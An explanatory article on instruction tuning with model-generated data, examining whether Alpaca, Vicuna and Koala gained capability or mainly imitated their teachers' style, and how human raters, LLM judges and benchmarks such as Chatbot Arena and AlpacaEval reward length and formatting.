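# Do instruction datasets written by stronger models make open language models more capable?

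## How a language model is taught to follow instructions

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is in a given text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT start out as these networks, and their developers then train them further to answer requests. The first step of this further training is usually instruction tuning, in which the model is trained on examples of instructions with good answers. Good answers are expensive to write by hand, so in 2023 several research groups took them from OpenAI's models instead and used them to tune LLaMA, a family of models from Meta. The resulting chatbots, including Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala, seemed to come close to OpenAI's own at a small fraction of the cost. Researchers have argued since then over whether answers written by a stronger model make a weaker one more capable or mainly make it sound like the stronger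 one.

### What a base model does with a question

In pretraining, the first stage, a developer gathers a very large amount of text, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability it gives, at each position, to the token that actually comes next. The error, called the loss, is minus the logarithm of that probability, added up over the text. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) gives an example with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A network that gives every token the same probability has a loss of 10.37 per token, and one that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. A model that has been pretrained but not trained as an assistant is called a base model.

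Given the words "The capital of Germany is", a good base model continues with "Berlin". Questions are harder, because in ordinary text an answer does not always follow a question. The question may be part of a list, in which case the most likely continuation is another question. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example from GPT-3, a base model from 2020. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 continued with similar requests about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. The post attributes this to GPT-3's training, which was to predict the next word of internet text rather than to do what a user asks. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios that GPT-3 in effect treats the prompt as text on a random webpage (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022).

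Whether a base model answers an instruction or continues the text depends a good deal on the wording around the instruction. In *Becoming self-instruct*, AlShikh, Daaboul and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to sort replies into answers and continuations, regardless of quality. Given only complete instructions, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA produced something that looked like an answer about half the time. When the researchers put the same instructions inside Alpaca's fixed template, which introduces the instruction and ends where the response should begin, the figure rose to 77% without further training.

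### One record and its loss

Instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning) trains a model to answer by default. Each record in the training data pairs an instruction with an answer. In one of Patel's examples, the instruction is "How many legs does a spider have?" and the answer begins "A spider has eight legs". Developers usually mark the boundary between instruction and answer with special tokens that occur nowhere else, because an ordinary word could also appear in the instruction.

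Write $x$ for the prompt, meaning the instruction and its markers, and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the answer. The loss on the record is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

This is the pretraining loss, except that the sum runs over the answer only. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (Shi, 2025) gives the same formula as the standard one. Leaving out the prompt is more a convention than a necessity, since Shi also tried including the instruction in the sum and found that this helped most on datasets with long instructions and short answers.

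Suppose that before tuning a model gives the tokens of the spider answer the following probabilities, which are invented.

| Token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| spider | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| has | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| eight | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| legs | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The total loss is about 2.2. The token "eight", which states the fact, accounts for a tenth of it. Nearly three quarters comes from "A", which is only one way to start the sentence. "Spiders have eight legs" or just "Eight" would have been equally true. At each position, training raises the score of the recorded token in proportion to one minus its probability, so here it raises the score of "A" four times as much as that of "eight". The formula doesn't distinguish tokens that carry content from tokens that reflect style. A student model that lowers this loss is therefore learning to reproduce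 the recorded answer's length, layout and tone as well as its content.

Real datasets can be more lopsided than the spider example. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, measured a set of legal questions in which citation strings make up 81% of the weight in the loss and the answers to be taught make up 5%. In mathematics, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, replaced each token of a correct solution with the model's next most likely alternatives and let the model finish from there. They called a token critical if every replacement led to a wrong answer, and often fewer than 12% of tokens qualified. Training on those alone beat ordinary tuning by 59.2 to 52.8, averaged over eleven maths benchmarks, for one of Alibaba's Qwen models, but only by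 39.2 to 38.7 for a Llama model. The models were trained on their own solutions, so the result is about which tokens to count in the loss, not about copying a teacher.

In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) had a strong proprietary model, the teacher, correct the failed steps of a small model that operates a web browser. The small model gave the teacher's wording far lower probability than its own, most of all in the written reasoning. The tokens that state the corrected action, such as which button to click, carried only a few percent of the loss. Ishmam and Marino caution that the improbable passages mix the teacher's style with its reasoning, so a high loss there is not due to wording alone.

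A model probably picks up the style of its training data early in training, because style repeats from record to record while most facts do not. AlShikh and colleagues saw something like this when they tuned two LLaMA models on about 410,000 examples. The share of answer-like replies levelled off at 90 to 95% after roughly 8,000 examples. They also tracked one change in content, whether the model stays neutral when asked to choose between chocolate and vanilla, and it was steepest at about the point where the form had settled. This fits the expected pattern, but it is only a single trait, picked by guesswork.

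### Two things called distillation

When a model wrote the answers, that model is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is called the student. The records are called model-generated instruction data. A student trained on a proprietary model's outputs to behave like that model is called an imitation model. People now call the whole procedure distillation, but the word also has an older, narrower sense in which the student receives much more information.

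In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a small network to match the probabilities that a large one gives to every possible output. If the large network has a score $s_k$ for each output $k$, its softened probabilities are

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}},$$

where a temperature $\tau$ above 1 flattens the distribution so that the smaller values count for more. The student's loss is then $-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$, with $q_k$ the student's own probability for output $k$. The gain over ordinary labels is easiest to see with pictures. As *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains, a teacher that gives high probability to several classes at once indicates that the image lies near the boundary between them, and a single label cannot carry that.

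The same holds for text. Suppose a teacher model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "Canberra" and 0.06 to "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is". Training a student to match the teacher's probabilities would give it both numbers, along with one for every other token in the vocabulary. The teacher's written answer contains the word "Canberra" but doesn't show how likely the alternatives were.

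*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders can normally collect replies from GPT-5 or Claude but cannot see the probabilities behind them. They can therefore only use the replies for instruction tuning. This is called sequence-level distillation, a term from work by Kim and Rush in 2016, and *SODA* counts Alpaca and Vicuna as examples. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a 2026 article in the newsletter Interconnects, argues that "synthetic data" would be a better description.

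Chen and colleagues also point out a weakness that training on probabilities for a fixed set of teacher texts would not fix. During tuning, the student always continues from the teacher's words, but in use it continues from its own, so an early mistake in a long answer carries over into everything after it.

### Style, capability and the breadth of the copying

A student model can resemble its teacher in style, in capability or in both. Style is the length, layout, tone and wording of an answer, regardless of whether the answer is correct. Capability is what a model gets right when it is prompted well and its answers are scored for correctness. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of an imitation model matching ChatGPT's style but not its capability. Both models explain how one family of reinforcement learning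 algorithms improves on an older one. Each opens with an overview, gives a numbered list of differences and closes with a summary, but ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct and the imitation model's is wrong throughout.

Style can also be measured without checking whether answers are true. Gudibande and colleagues took prompts that ChatGPT had answered with a list and measured how often other models also produced one. The LLaMA base model did so 13% of the time, and the model trained on the most imitation data did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself, when sampled a second time, produced a list 83% of the time, so the imitation model nearly matched it on this measure.

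They also distinguish local imitation from broad imitation. Local imitation copies a teacher on one task, such as judging the sentiment of tweets, and needs only examples of that task. Broad imitation aims to match the teacher's behaviour across all kinds of request, so the data has to cover an immense variety of requests, and the student has to generalise from them as the teacher would. Success at local imitation is therefore weak evidence about broad imitation, which is what a general chatbot needs.

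### Three comparisons

The claim that instruction data "improved" a model can rest on any of three comparisons, and each answers a different question.

The simplest comparison is between a tuned model and its own base model. It shows what tuning adds, whoever wrote the answers, but only if the base model is tested fairly, which is easy to get wrong. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five maths benchmarks, changing only the text around the question. The average score was 0.0 with a wrapper that describes a conversation between a user and an assistant, 23.8 with four worked examples in front, and 38.2 with the bare question. Anyone who used the first figure as the baseline could credit a tuning dataset with 38 points that the base model could already score without it. Liu and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5 base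 models answered every bare question they were given, whereas the base version of DeepSeek-V3 did so least often of the models tested. They suspect that Qwen's pretraining text already contained questions joined to answers, in which case the Qwen base models are not quite untuned.

Testing whether a stronger model's answers help requires comparing two datasets on the same base model. Training on either dataset teaches the model to answer instructions, so that benefit cancels out. If one dataset's answers come from a strong model and the other's from people, and the instructions, number of records and training settings are the same, any difference in capability is due to the answers. If the instructions also differ, they may be the cause.

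To compare the effects of better data and a better base model, experimenters vary both. For example, they might tune a small and a large base model on increasing amounts of the same data and see which change affects the scores more. The result holds for the amounts tried, but may not hold for a dataset a hundred times the size.

In 2022, OpenAI reported that its raters preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. The two models differed in size as well as tuning, and the comparison measured preference, which depends on both style and capability. OpenAI did not present the result as a gain in capability. It described tuning as unlocking what GPT-3 could already do. The tuning, which also used human rankings of answers, took less than 2% of the computing and data used in pretraining. Other researchers later proposed a similar but stronger idea,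 the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that nearly all of a model's knowledge and capability comes from pretraining.

Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala are all LLaMA models and share the same architecture, or network design. Differences between them can come from the data, the training settings or the number of parameters, so comparing them doesn't show which architecture is better.

### The share of the gap closed

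Raw gains are hard to compare across benchmarks, so it helps to express them as a fraction of the distance between the base model and the teacher:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{base}}{\text{teacher} - \text{base}}.$$

In the invented cases below, the teacher always scores 80.

| Case | Base | Student | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on the teacher's answers | 40 | 50 | 25% |
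| Tuned on human answers to the same instructions | 40 | 48 | 20% |
| Tuned on the teacher's answers, base badly prompted | 20 | 50 | 50% |
| Larger base, tuned on the teacher's answers | 60 | 65 | 25% |

Tuning on the teacher's answers raises the student's score by 10 points, which closes a quarter of the gap between student and teacher. Human answers would have raised it by 8 points, or a fifth of the gap, so only 2 of the 10 points come from using the teacher's answers instead of human ones. A careless prompt for the base model doubles the apparent benefit of tuning, even though the tuned student is the same. After tuning, the larger model scores 15 points higher than the smaller one but closes the same share of the gap, because the measure counts only the gain from tuning and not what the base model could already do.

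The share is negative when tuning lowers the score. It is also unreliable when the teacher and base model have similar scores. If the base model scores 78 and the teacher scores 80, one point of noise equals half the gap.

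## What the makers of Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala built and measured

Alpaca's training data came from a method that Wang, Kordi and colleagues described in *Self-Instruct* (2022). They wanted instruction data that people did not have to write, so they generated it with the same model they meant to tune, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. People wrote only 175 seed tasks, each with one instruction and one worked example, and a four-step loop produced the rest.

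1. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two that GPT-3 wrote earlier, and puts them in a numbered list under the words "Come up with a series of tasks". GPT-3 continues the list.
2. GPT-3 sorts the new instructions into classification tasks, which have a small fixed set of possible answers, and all others. It has 31 labelled examples in its prompt to go by.
3. GPT-3 writes examples for each instruction, normally the input first and then the output. For classification tasks it writes the label first and then an input to fit. Without this change the inputs leaned towards one label: for a task about spotting grammar errors, GPT-3 mostly wrote sentences that had none.
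4. The program throws out any instruction whose wording overlaps too much with one already in the pool, or that mentions things like images, which GPT-3 cannot process. It also removes duplicate examples and examples that give different outputs for the same input. What remains joins the pool.

The first step makes use of the same tendency that made GPT-3 a poor assistant, which is to follow a request with more requests.

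The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, for about $600. One of the researchers checked 200 records and judged that 92% of the instructions were valid tasks, but only 58% of the outputs were correct and 54% of the records were right in every part. Tuning GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. An OpenAI model tuned on human-written answers scored 40.8. The score measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, and the untuned GPT-3 did badly largely because it produced irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop.

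GPT-3 generated the data it was then trained on, so apart from the seeds, the data contained only what GPT-3 could already produce. Nearly half the records were also flawed. Most of the 33-point gain must therefore have come from getting the model to attempt the task and then stop, not from new knowledge.

Wang and colleagues also tried a stronger teacher. They kept the instructions and inputs but had text-davinci-003, the best OpenAI instruction-tuned model available to them, rewrite all the outputs. The researchers then rated answers to 252 new instructions of the kind users might give, and GPT-3 tuned on the rewritten data did 10% better than GPT-3 tuned on the original data. More data from the old teacher had almost stopped helping after 16,000 instructions. Because only the outputs changed, the comparison is a fair test of whether a better teacher helps. But about two in five of the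 original outputs were wrong, so the test doesn't show how text-davinci-003 compares with careful human writers.

### Alpaca

For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues had text-davinci-003 write both 52,000 instructions and the answers to them, starting from the same 175 seeds and using a simplified version of the loop. This cost less than $500. They then tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the result, which took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100.

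Alpaca's five student authors compared its answers with text-davinci-003's on prompts from the Self-Instruct test set, without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89.

That is a small sample. Alpaca's win rate is $90/179 = 50.3\%$, and the standard error of a proportion near one half is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{179}} \approx 0.037,$$

which gives a 95% interval of about 7 points either way, from 43% to 58%. A model that would lose 55 comparisons out of every 100 could easily produce a result like this one. The interval covers only the luck of the draw. It takes no account of anything the raters had in common, and all five had built one of the two models.

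*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a later and larger test by the same group, used 805 prompts from several public test sets. A LLaMA 7B model tuned on 10,000 of Alpaca's examples had a win rate of 44% against text-davinci-003. The margin of error is about 3 points, so the shortfall is modest but real, though the model was tuned on only a fifth of Alpaca's data.

The original test also left out the untuned LLaMA, so it doesn't measure what the 52,000 examples added. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, a trait carried over from text-davinci-003. The raters judged Alpaca and text-davinci-003 even, but the researchers found that Alpaca made things up often, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though Dodoma replaced it in 1974.

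### Vicuna and "90% of ChatGPT quality"

LMSYS, a group of students and academics at Berkeley and other universities, built *Vicuna* (2023). They collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT, rather than paying to generate data with a model. Real users had written the instructions, and many conversations had several turns. The group removed some poor or inappropriate conversations, split long ones into pieces and tuned LLaMA 13B on what remained, computing the loss only on the chatbot's turns.

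Training Vicuna on ChatGPT's output took a day on eight processors and cost about $300. That is roughly 190 processor-hours, less than 0.2% of the 135,000 that LMSYS lists for pretraining the base model, LLaMA 13B.

To evaluate Vicuna, LMSYS wanted harder questions than Self-Instruct's. They thought good chatbots answered Self-Instruct's questions too well for people to tell the answers apart easily. This may also help explain Alpaca's tie. LMSYS used GPT-4 to write ten questions in each of eight categories, including role-play, coding and estimation problems. For each question, they gave GPT-4 Vicuna's answer and another chatbot's, and it scored both out of 10. LMSYS then added up each chatbot's scores over the 80 questions.

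| Vicuna's opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Lower total as a share of the higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 74% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 83% |
| Bard (Google) | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The well-known claim that Vicuna has 90% of ChatGPT's quality comes from the last row, where $638/693 = 0.92$. This is the ratio of the two models' total scores on 80 questions, which average 8.0 points per question for Vicuna and 8.7 for ChatGPT. It doesn't measure how often Vicuna did as well as ChatGPT. If Vicuna had scored 8.0 and ChatGPT 8.7 on every question, Vicuna would have lost all 80 and the ratio would still be 92%. GPT-4 rated Vicuna as equal or better on 45% of the questions and ChatGPT as better on the other 55%.

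By the same arithmetic, the first row of the table puts untuned LLaMA at 74% of Vicuna's quality, even though GPT-4 preferred Vicuna on more than 90% of the questions. A ratio of summed scores will look high when even weak answers get six points out of ten. A model's score also depends on which model it is compared with. GPT-4 gave the same 80 Vicuna answers 638 points beside ChatGPT's and 704 beside Alpaca's.

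LMSYS attached an asterisk to the 90% and called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". They noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics, and that Vicuna was weak at mathematics and reasoning. A judge's preferences for length and layout are another problem. An overall score of around 90% also averages over large differences between types of question. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up study by some of the same researchers, reported results for each type. Vicuna-13B won 47.5% of its humanities comparisons against a mixed field of models, not far behind the 53.8% won by GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In mathematics, Vicuna-13B won 18.0% and GPT-3.5 won 63.8%.

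### Koala and the case for curated data

Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) built Koala at Berkeley during the same weeks. They also tuned LLaMA 13B, using a mixture of datasets, and trained two versions to see which parts of the mixture mattered.

The Koala team trained Koala-Distill on what it called distillation data, which came from two sources. The first was about 30,000 ShareGPT conversations, left from 60,000 after the team removed duplicates and everything not in English. The second was a public collection of questions, each answered by both people and ChatGPT, with about 60,000 human answers and 27,000 ChatGPT answers. People therefore wrote about half of the distillation examples, counting each conversation or answer as one example.

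Koala-All used all of this together with a set of open datasets:

- Alpaca's 52,000 examples
- about 30,000 examples from a public instruction collection, covering school mathematics, songs and screenplays
- about 160,000 pairs of chatbot replies that people had rated for helpfulness and harmlessness
- about 20,000 rated pairs of model answers to questions
- about 93,000 rated comparisons of model-written summaries

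When the data included both a preferred and a rejected answer, the researchers trained Koala-All on both, putting a marker before each to identify which it was. At test time, they always used the marker for a preferred answer.

Koala's makers tested it on two sets of 180 prompts each. The first contained the Self-Instruct prompts that Alpaca's makers had used. The second contained real queries that people had posted online. The researchers removed queries that closely resembled the training data, and they dropped coding questions because the raters could not check the answers reliably. About 100 crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compared pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

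Koala-All and Alpaca performed about equally on the Self-Instruct prompts. On the real queries, raters preferred Koala-All nearly half the time and rated it at least as good as Alpaca 70% of the time, so it won roughly 60% of the comparisons that had a winner. Geng and colleagues point out that the real queries are more similar to Koala's training data than to Alpaca's. Since the Self-Instruct prompts are closer to Alpaca's, each model did relatively better on prompts that resembled its training data. Koala-All won or tied against ChatGPT in just over half the cases.

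Koala-All did slightly worse than Koala-Distill on both test sets, although Geng and colleagues say the difference may not be significant. They had expected the extra data to help. They concluded that ChatGPT's conversations were so good that adding even twice as much other data brought no clear improvement. They also concluded that developers could build a good assistant entirely on answers from stronger models, provided the prompts resembled those of real users.

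The experiment did not compare model-generated data with human data, so it does not show that model-generated data is better. Koala-Distill contained tens of thousands of human answers. Most of what Koala-All added was written by models, including Alpaca's 52,000 examples and both answers in every rated pair, and people had contributed mainly the ratings. Raters had also rejected many of the added answers. The result is better evidence about the effect of adding mixed and partly off-topic data to a more relevant set, which apparently does little good.

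Geng and colleagues wrote that their results "might imply" that the community should put more effort into curating good datasets, since this might do more for safety, accuracy and capability than making models bigger. But they had tuned a base model of only one size, so their experiment didn't test the effect of making models bigger. When the same group later varied both the data and the base model, they favoured better base models. The Koala post had already hinted at this when it reported that Koala sometimes stated falsehoods in a very confident tone, and suggested that small models may learn the confident style of large ones before they reach the same level of accuracy.

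### The first Chatbot Arena ranking

The makers of the models ran all of these tests, and each test used different prompts and judges. The first common test on a large scale was Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types any question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one before the site reveals their names. LMSYS, the group behind Vicuna, launched it in April 2023. The first ranking, of 3 May 2023, used 4,700 votes on nine models, four of them versions of LLaMA 13B (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2023). A week later, *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (LMSYS, 2023) extended the ranking to 13,000 votes on thirteen models.

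| Model | Rating, 3 May | Rating, 10 May | Expected win rate against LLaMA-13B (3 May) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 1169 | 1083 | 80% |
| Koala-13B | 1082 | 1022 | 70% |
| Alpaca-13B | 1008 | 904 | 61% |
| LLaMA-13B, untuned | 932 | 826 | – |

The ratings are on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Only differences between ratings mean anything. If model A has rating $R_A$ and model B has rating $R_B$, the expected win rate of A against B is

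$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

Vicuna was rated 237 points above LLaMA on 3 May, so its expected win rate against LLaMA was $1/(1 + 10^{-237/400}) \approx 0.80$. It was rated 161 points above Alpaca, which gave an expected win rate of 0.72. After each vote, model A's rating changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $E_A$ is A's expected win rate, and the constant $K$ sets the size of the change. An unexpected win therefore raises a rating more than an expected one.

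People who typed their own questions ranked the three tuned models in a clear order, all above their base model, LLaMA. But Alpaca's lead over LLaMA was fairly small. Under the formula, untuned LLaMA would beat Alpaca about two times in five.

The first ranking gave no error margins, and they would have been wide. Nine models make 36 pairs, so 4,700 votes come to about 130 per pair, leaving an uncertainty of about 9 percentage points in each pair's win rate. The votes were also spread unevenly, because the organisers at first deliberately matched models they expected to be strong. The ratings were updated after each vote, so they also depended on the order of the votes. By December, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) had replaced this system with the Bradley-Terry model, which gave considerably more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals. The four LLaMA models kept their order between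 the two May rankings, but Oasst-Pythia-12B's lead over Alpaca fell from 57 rating points to 24 in a week.

The second ranking also included the models that the open ones imitated. GPT-3.5-turbo had a rating of 1155, 72 points above Vicuna, which gives Vicuna an expected win rate of about 40% against it. This is compatible with "90% of ChatGPT quality" because that figure is a ratio of summed scores rather than a win rate. GPT-4 was 191 points above Vicuna and won 82% of their matches, excluding ties.

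### What the shared base model controls for

All four models in the table began as LLaMA 13B, so neither size nor pretraining can explain why voters preferred Vicuna to Alpaca. The difference has to come from fine-tuning, but almost everything about the two models' fine-tuning was different. Alpaca was trained on text-davinci-003's responses to instructions written by a model, while Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's responses to instructions written by users. Vicuna also trained on passages of up to 2,048 tokens, four times Alpaca's limit.

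The datasets also differed greatly in size and format. Zheng and colleagues count 4.4 million tokens in Alpaca's dataset, which has one question and one answer per record, with answers averaging 65 tokens. They count 370 million tokens in the ShareGPT data, which the Vicuna group had by then expanded to 125,000 conversations, with about three exchanges per record and answers averaging 373 tokens. Any of these differences could account for Vicuna's lead, including the greater length of its answers, which voters may like for its own sake. The cause is easier to see for Koala, which did worse in votes on conversations in other languages. LMSYS attributed this to Koala's training data, and its makers had removed everything that wasn't in English.

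Untuned LLaMA is also an unfair baseline in a chat. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, the user asks for three ways that the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. LLaMA-13B kept repeating that they increase the money supply. Vicuna-13B gave three paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment, and GPT-4 judged the answer accurate. But the first paragraph has the effect on interest rates backwards, stating that bond purchases may push mortgage rates up. Vicuna was clearly the better assistant here, but it isn't clear that tuning had added any knowledge of economics.

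Zheng and colleagues therefore tested several of these models on two benchmarks. The first was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, with five worked examples in the prompt to give untuned models a fair chance. The second was MT-Bench, a set of 80 open questions with follow-ups, on which GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. The table below gives the share of the gap that each model closed, based on these scores and with GPT-3.5 as the teacher.

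| Model | MMLU | Share of gap closed | MT-Bench | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, untuned | 35.2 | – | 2.74 | – |
| Vicuna-7B, 3,000 selected conversations | 37.3 | 6% | 5.95 | 62% |
| Vicuna-7B, all conversations | 47.1 | 34% | 6.00 | 63% |
| LLaMA-13B, untuned | 47.0 | – | 2.61 | – |
| Vicuna-13B, all conversations | 52.1 | 22% | 6.39 | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.0 | – | 7.94 | – |

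Training on 3,000 conversations gave the 7B model nearly all of its gain on MT-Bench but hardly changed its MMLU score. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a small set of good conversations quickly teaches the style that GPT-4 rates highly. The selected conversations came from GPT-4, and the model went through them five times instead of three, so the two Vicuna-7B models differ in more than the amount of training data. Alpaca-7B, trained on about as many tokens as the 3,000 conversations contain, scored higher than that model on MMLU (40.1) but lower on MT-Bench (4.54).

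The full set of conversations did raise the exam score, by 12 points for the 7B model and 5 for the 13B model. Style is less likely to explain this gain, because a multiple-choice exam gives no extra credit for long, well-organised answers. The gain is the best sign in this early work that a stronger model's answers could improve capability, although the models may not have learned new facts. For the 7B model, the gain was roughly as large as that from moving to a bigger base model. LLaMA-13B scored 47.0 without any tuning, almost exactly what the 7B model scored after training on all 370 million tokens.

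## How human raters and model judges reward style

A preference score records which answer a reader liked better, so correctness affects it only when the reader notices an error. The reader may be a person or a model judge, which is a language model that scores or compares other models' answers, and both overlook errors. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten maths questions. They showed it each pair in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 comparisons it accepted a wrong answer as correct, including on problems it could solve when asked separately. With a reference solution in the prompt, it made this mistake 3 times.

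A simple formula shows what follows for scores. Let $c$ be the amount by which answer A is more correct than answer B, as far as the reader can tell, and $s$ the amount by which its style is more appealing. If the reader gives these the weights $a$ and $b$, then

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ac + bs)}}.$$

Suppose tuning improves a model's style enough to make $bs = 1$ but leaves its correctness unchanged, so that $c = 0$. The tuned model then wins 73% of comparisons with the untuned model.

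Human raters give weight to style. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that overall preference scores under-represent factual errors and that raters prefer more assertive answers. This matters for imitation models because Koala's developers had noticed that it stated falsehoods confidently.

### Order and length

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the order of answers affects a model judge's verdict. They had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question in MT-Bench twice to get pairs of similar quality, then showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. In most of the inconsistent cases, the judge preferred whichever answer came first.

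The order of the answers affects a model judge's verdict most when the two models being compared are close in quality. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) describes a test in which GPT-4 compared Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT on 80 questions. Vicuna won 51% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 24% when it came second. Against the weaker Alpaca-13B, it won 92.5% in either position. When ChatGPT was the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT in 2.5% of comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second.

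Evaluators can cancel position bias by asking for a verdict in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer wins twice. Swapping the order doesn't correct a bias toward longer answers, because a wordy model's answers are longer in either position.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether model judges rate longer answers higher. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased items before the originals. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded answer better in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 2.

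GPT-4 resisted such crude padding, but length still affected its judgments. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. All of these judges leaned towards longer answers, and GPT-4 rated answers with minor factual errors above answers that were correct but short.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each of a model's answers with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo. The model's score is its win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how much the score depended on length by prompting the same model to give longer or shorter answers. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against itself by definition, but its score rose to 64.3% when it was asked to answer in as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9%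 when it was asked to be concise.

To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For a model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$,

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\mathrm{sd}(\ell_m - \ell_b)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The terms $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ stand for the two models' general strength. The middle term contains the difference between the lengths of their answers, $\ell_m - \ell_b$, divided by its standard deviation. The tanh function flattens large differences, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from growing further, and $\phi_m$ is the weight of length in verdicts on model $m$. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and the $\psi$ values let difficulty affect the two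 models differently.

The correction sets the length difference to zero and averages the resulting win probabilities over all the instructions. This estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. In an invented example that omits the instruction term, a model has $\theta_m - \theta_b = -0.4$ and $\phi_m = 1$, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Its uncorrected win rate is $\sigma(-0.4 + 0.76) = 59\%$, and its length-controlled win rate is $\sigma(-0.4) = 40\%$.

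After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% across the three prompts. Rankings on the March 2024 leaderboard also changed. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, moved up 20 places as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. Guanaco-13B, an open chatbot built on LLaMA, fell 12 places. Near the top, three open models that their developers had tuned on preference data fell 8 places each. Dubois and colleagues note that this would be expected if open models had been exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers.

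The corrected ranking also matched Chatbot Arena's more closely. Over 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.07$). The Arena votes in this comparison came from people and were not corrected for length. If correcting GPT-4 Turbo's judgments for length brings them closer to people's, length probably affects its judgments more than it affects theirs.

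### Lists, headings and Chatbot Arena's style control

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that human raters, GPT-4 and leading reward models (models that score answers during training) all favour answers with lists, bold text, links and emojis. Biased examples making up less than 1% of a reward model's training data were enough to give it a strong preference for such formatting.

Chatbot Arena's operators estimated the effect on human votes in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The Arena's ratings come from a logistic regression that explains each vote by which two models were competing. LMSYS added four features of the answers, namely their length in tokens and their numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. Each feature enters as a relative difference,

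$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B},$$

which LMSYS then normalises so that the coefficients are comparable. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure before normalising, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
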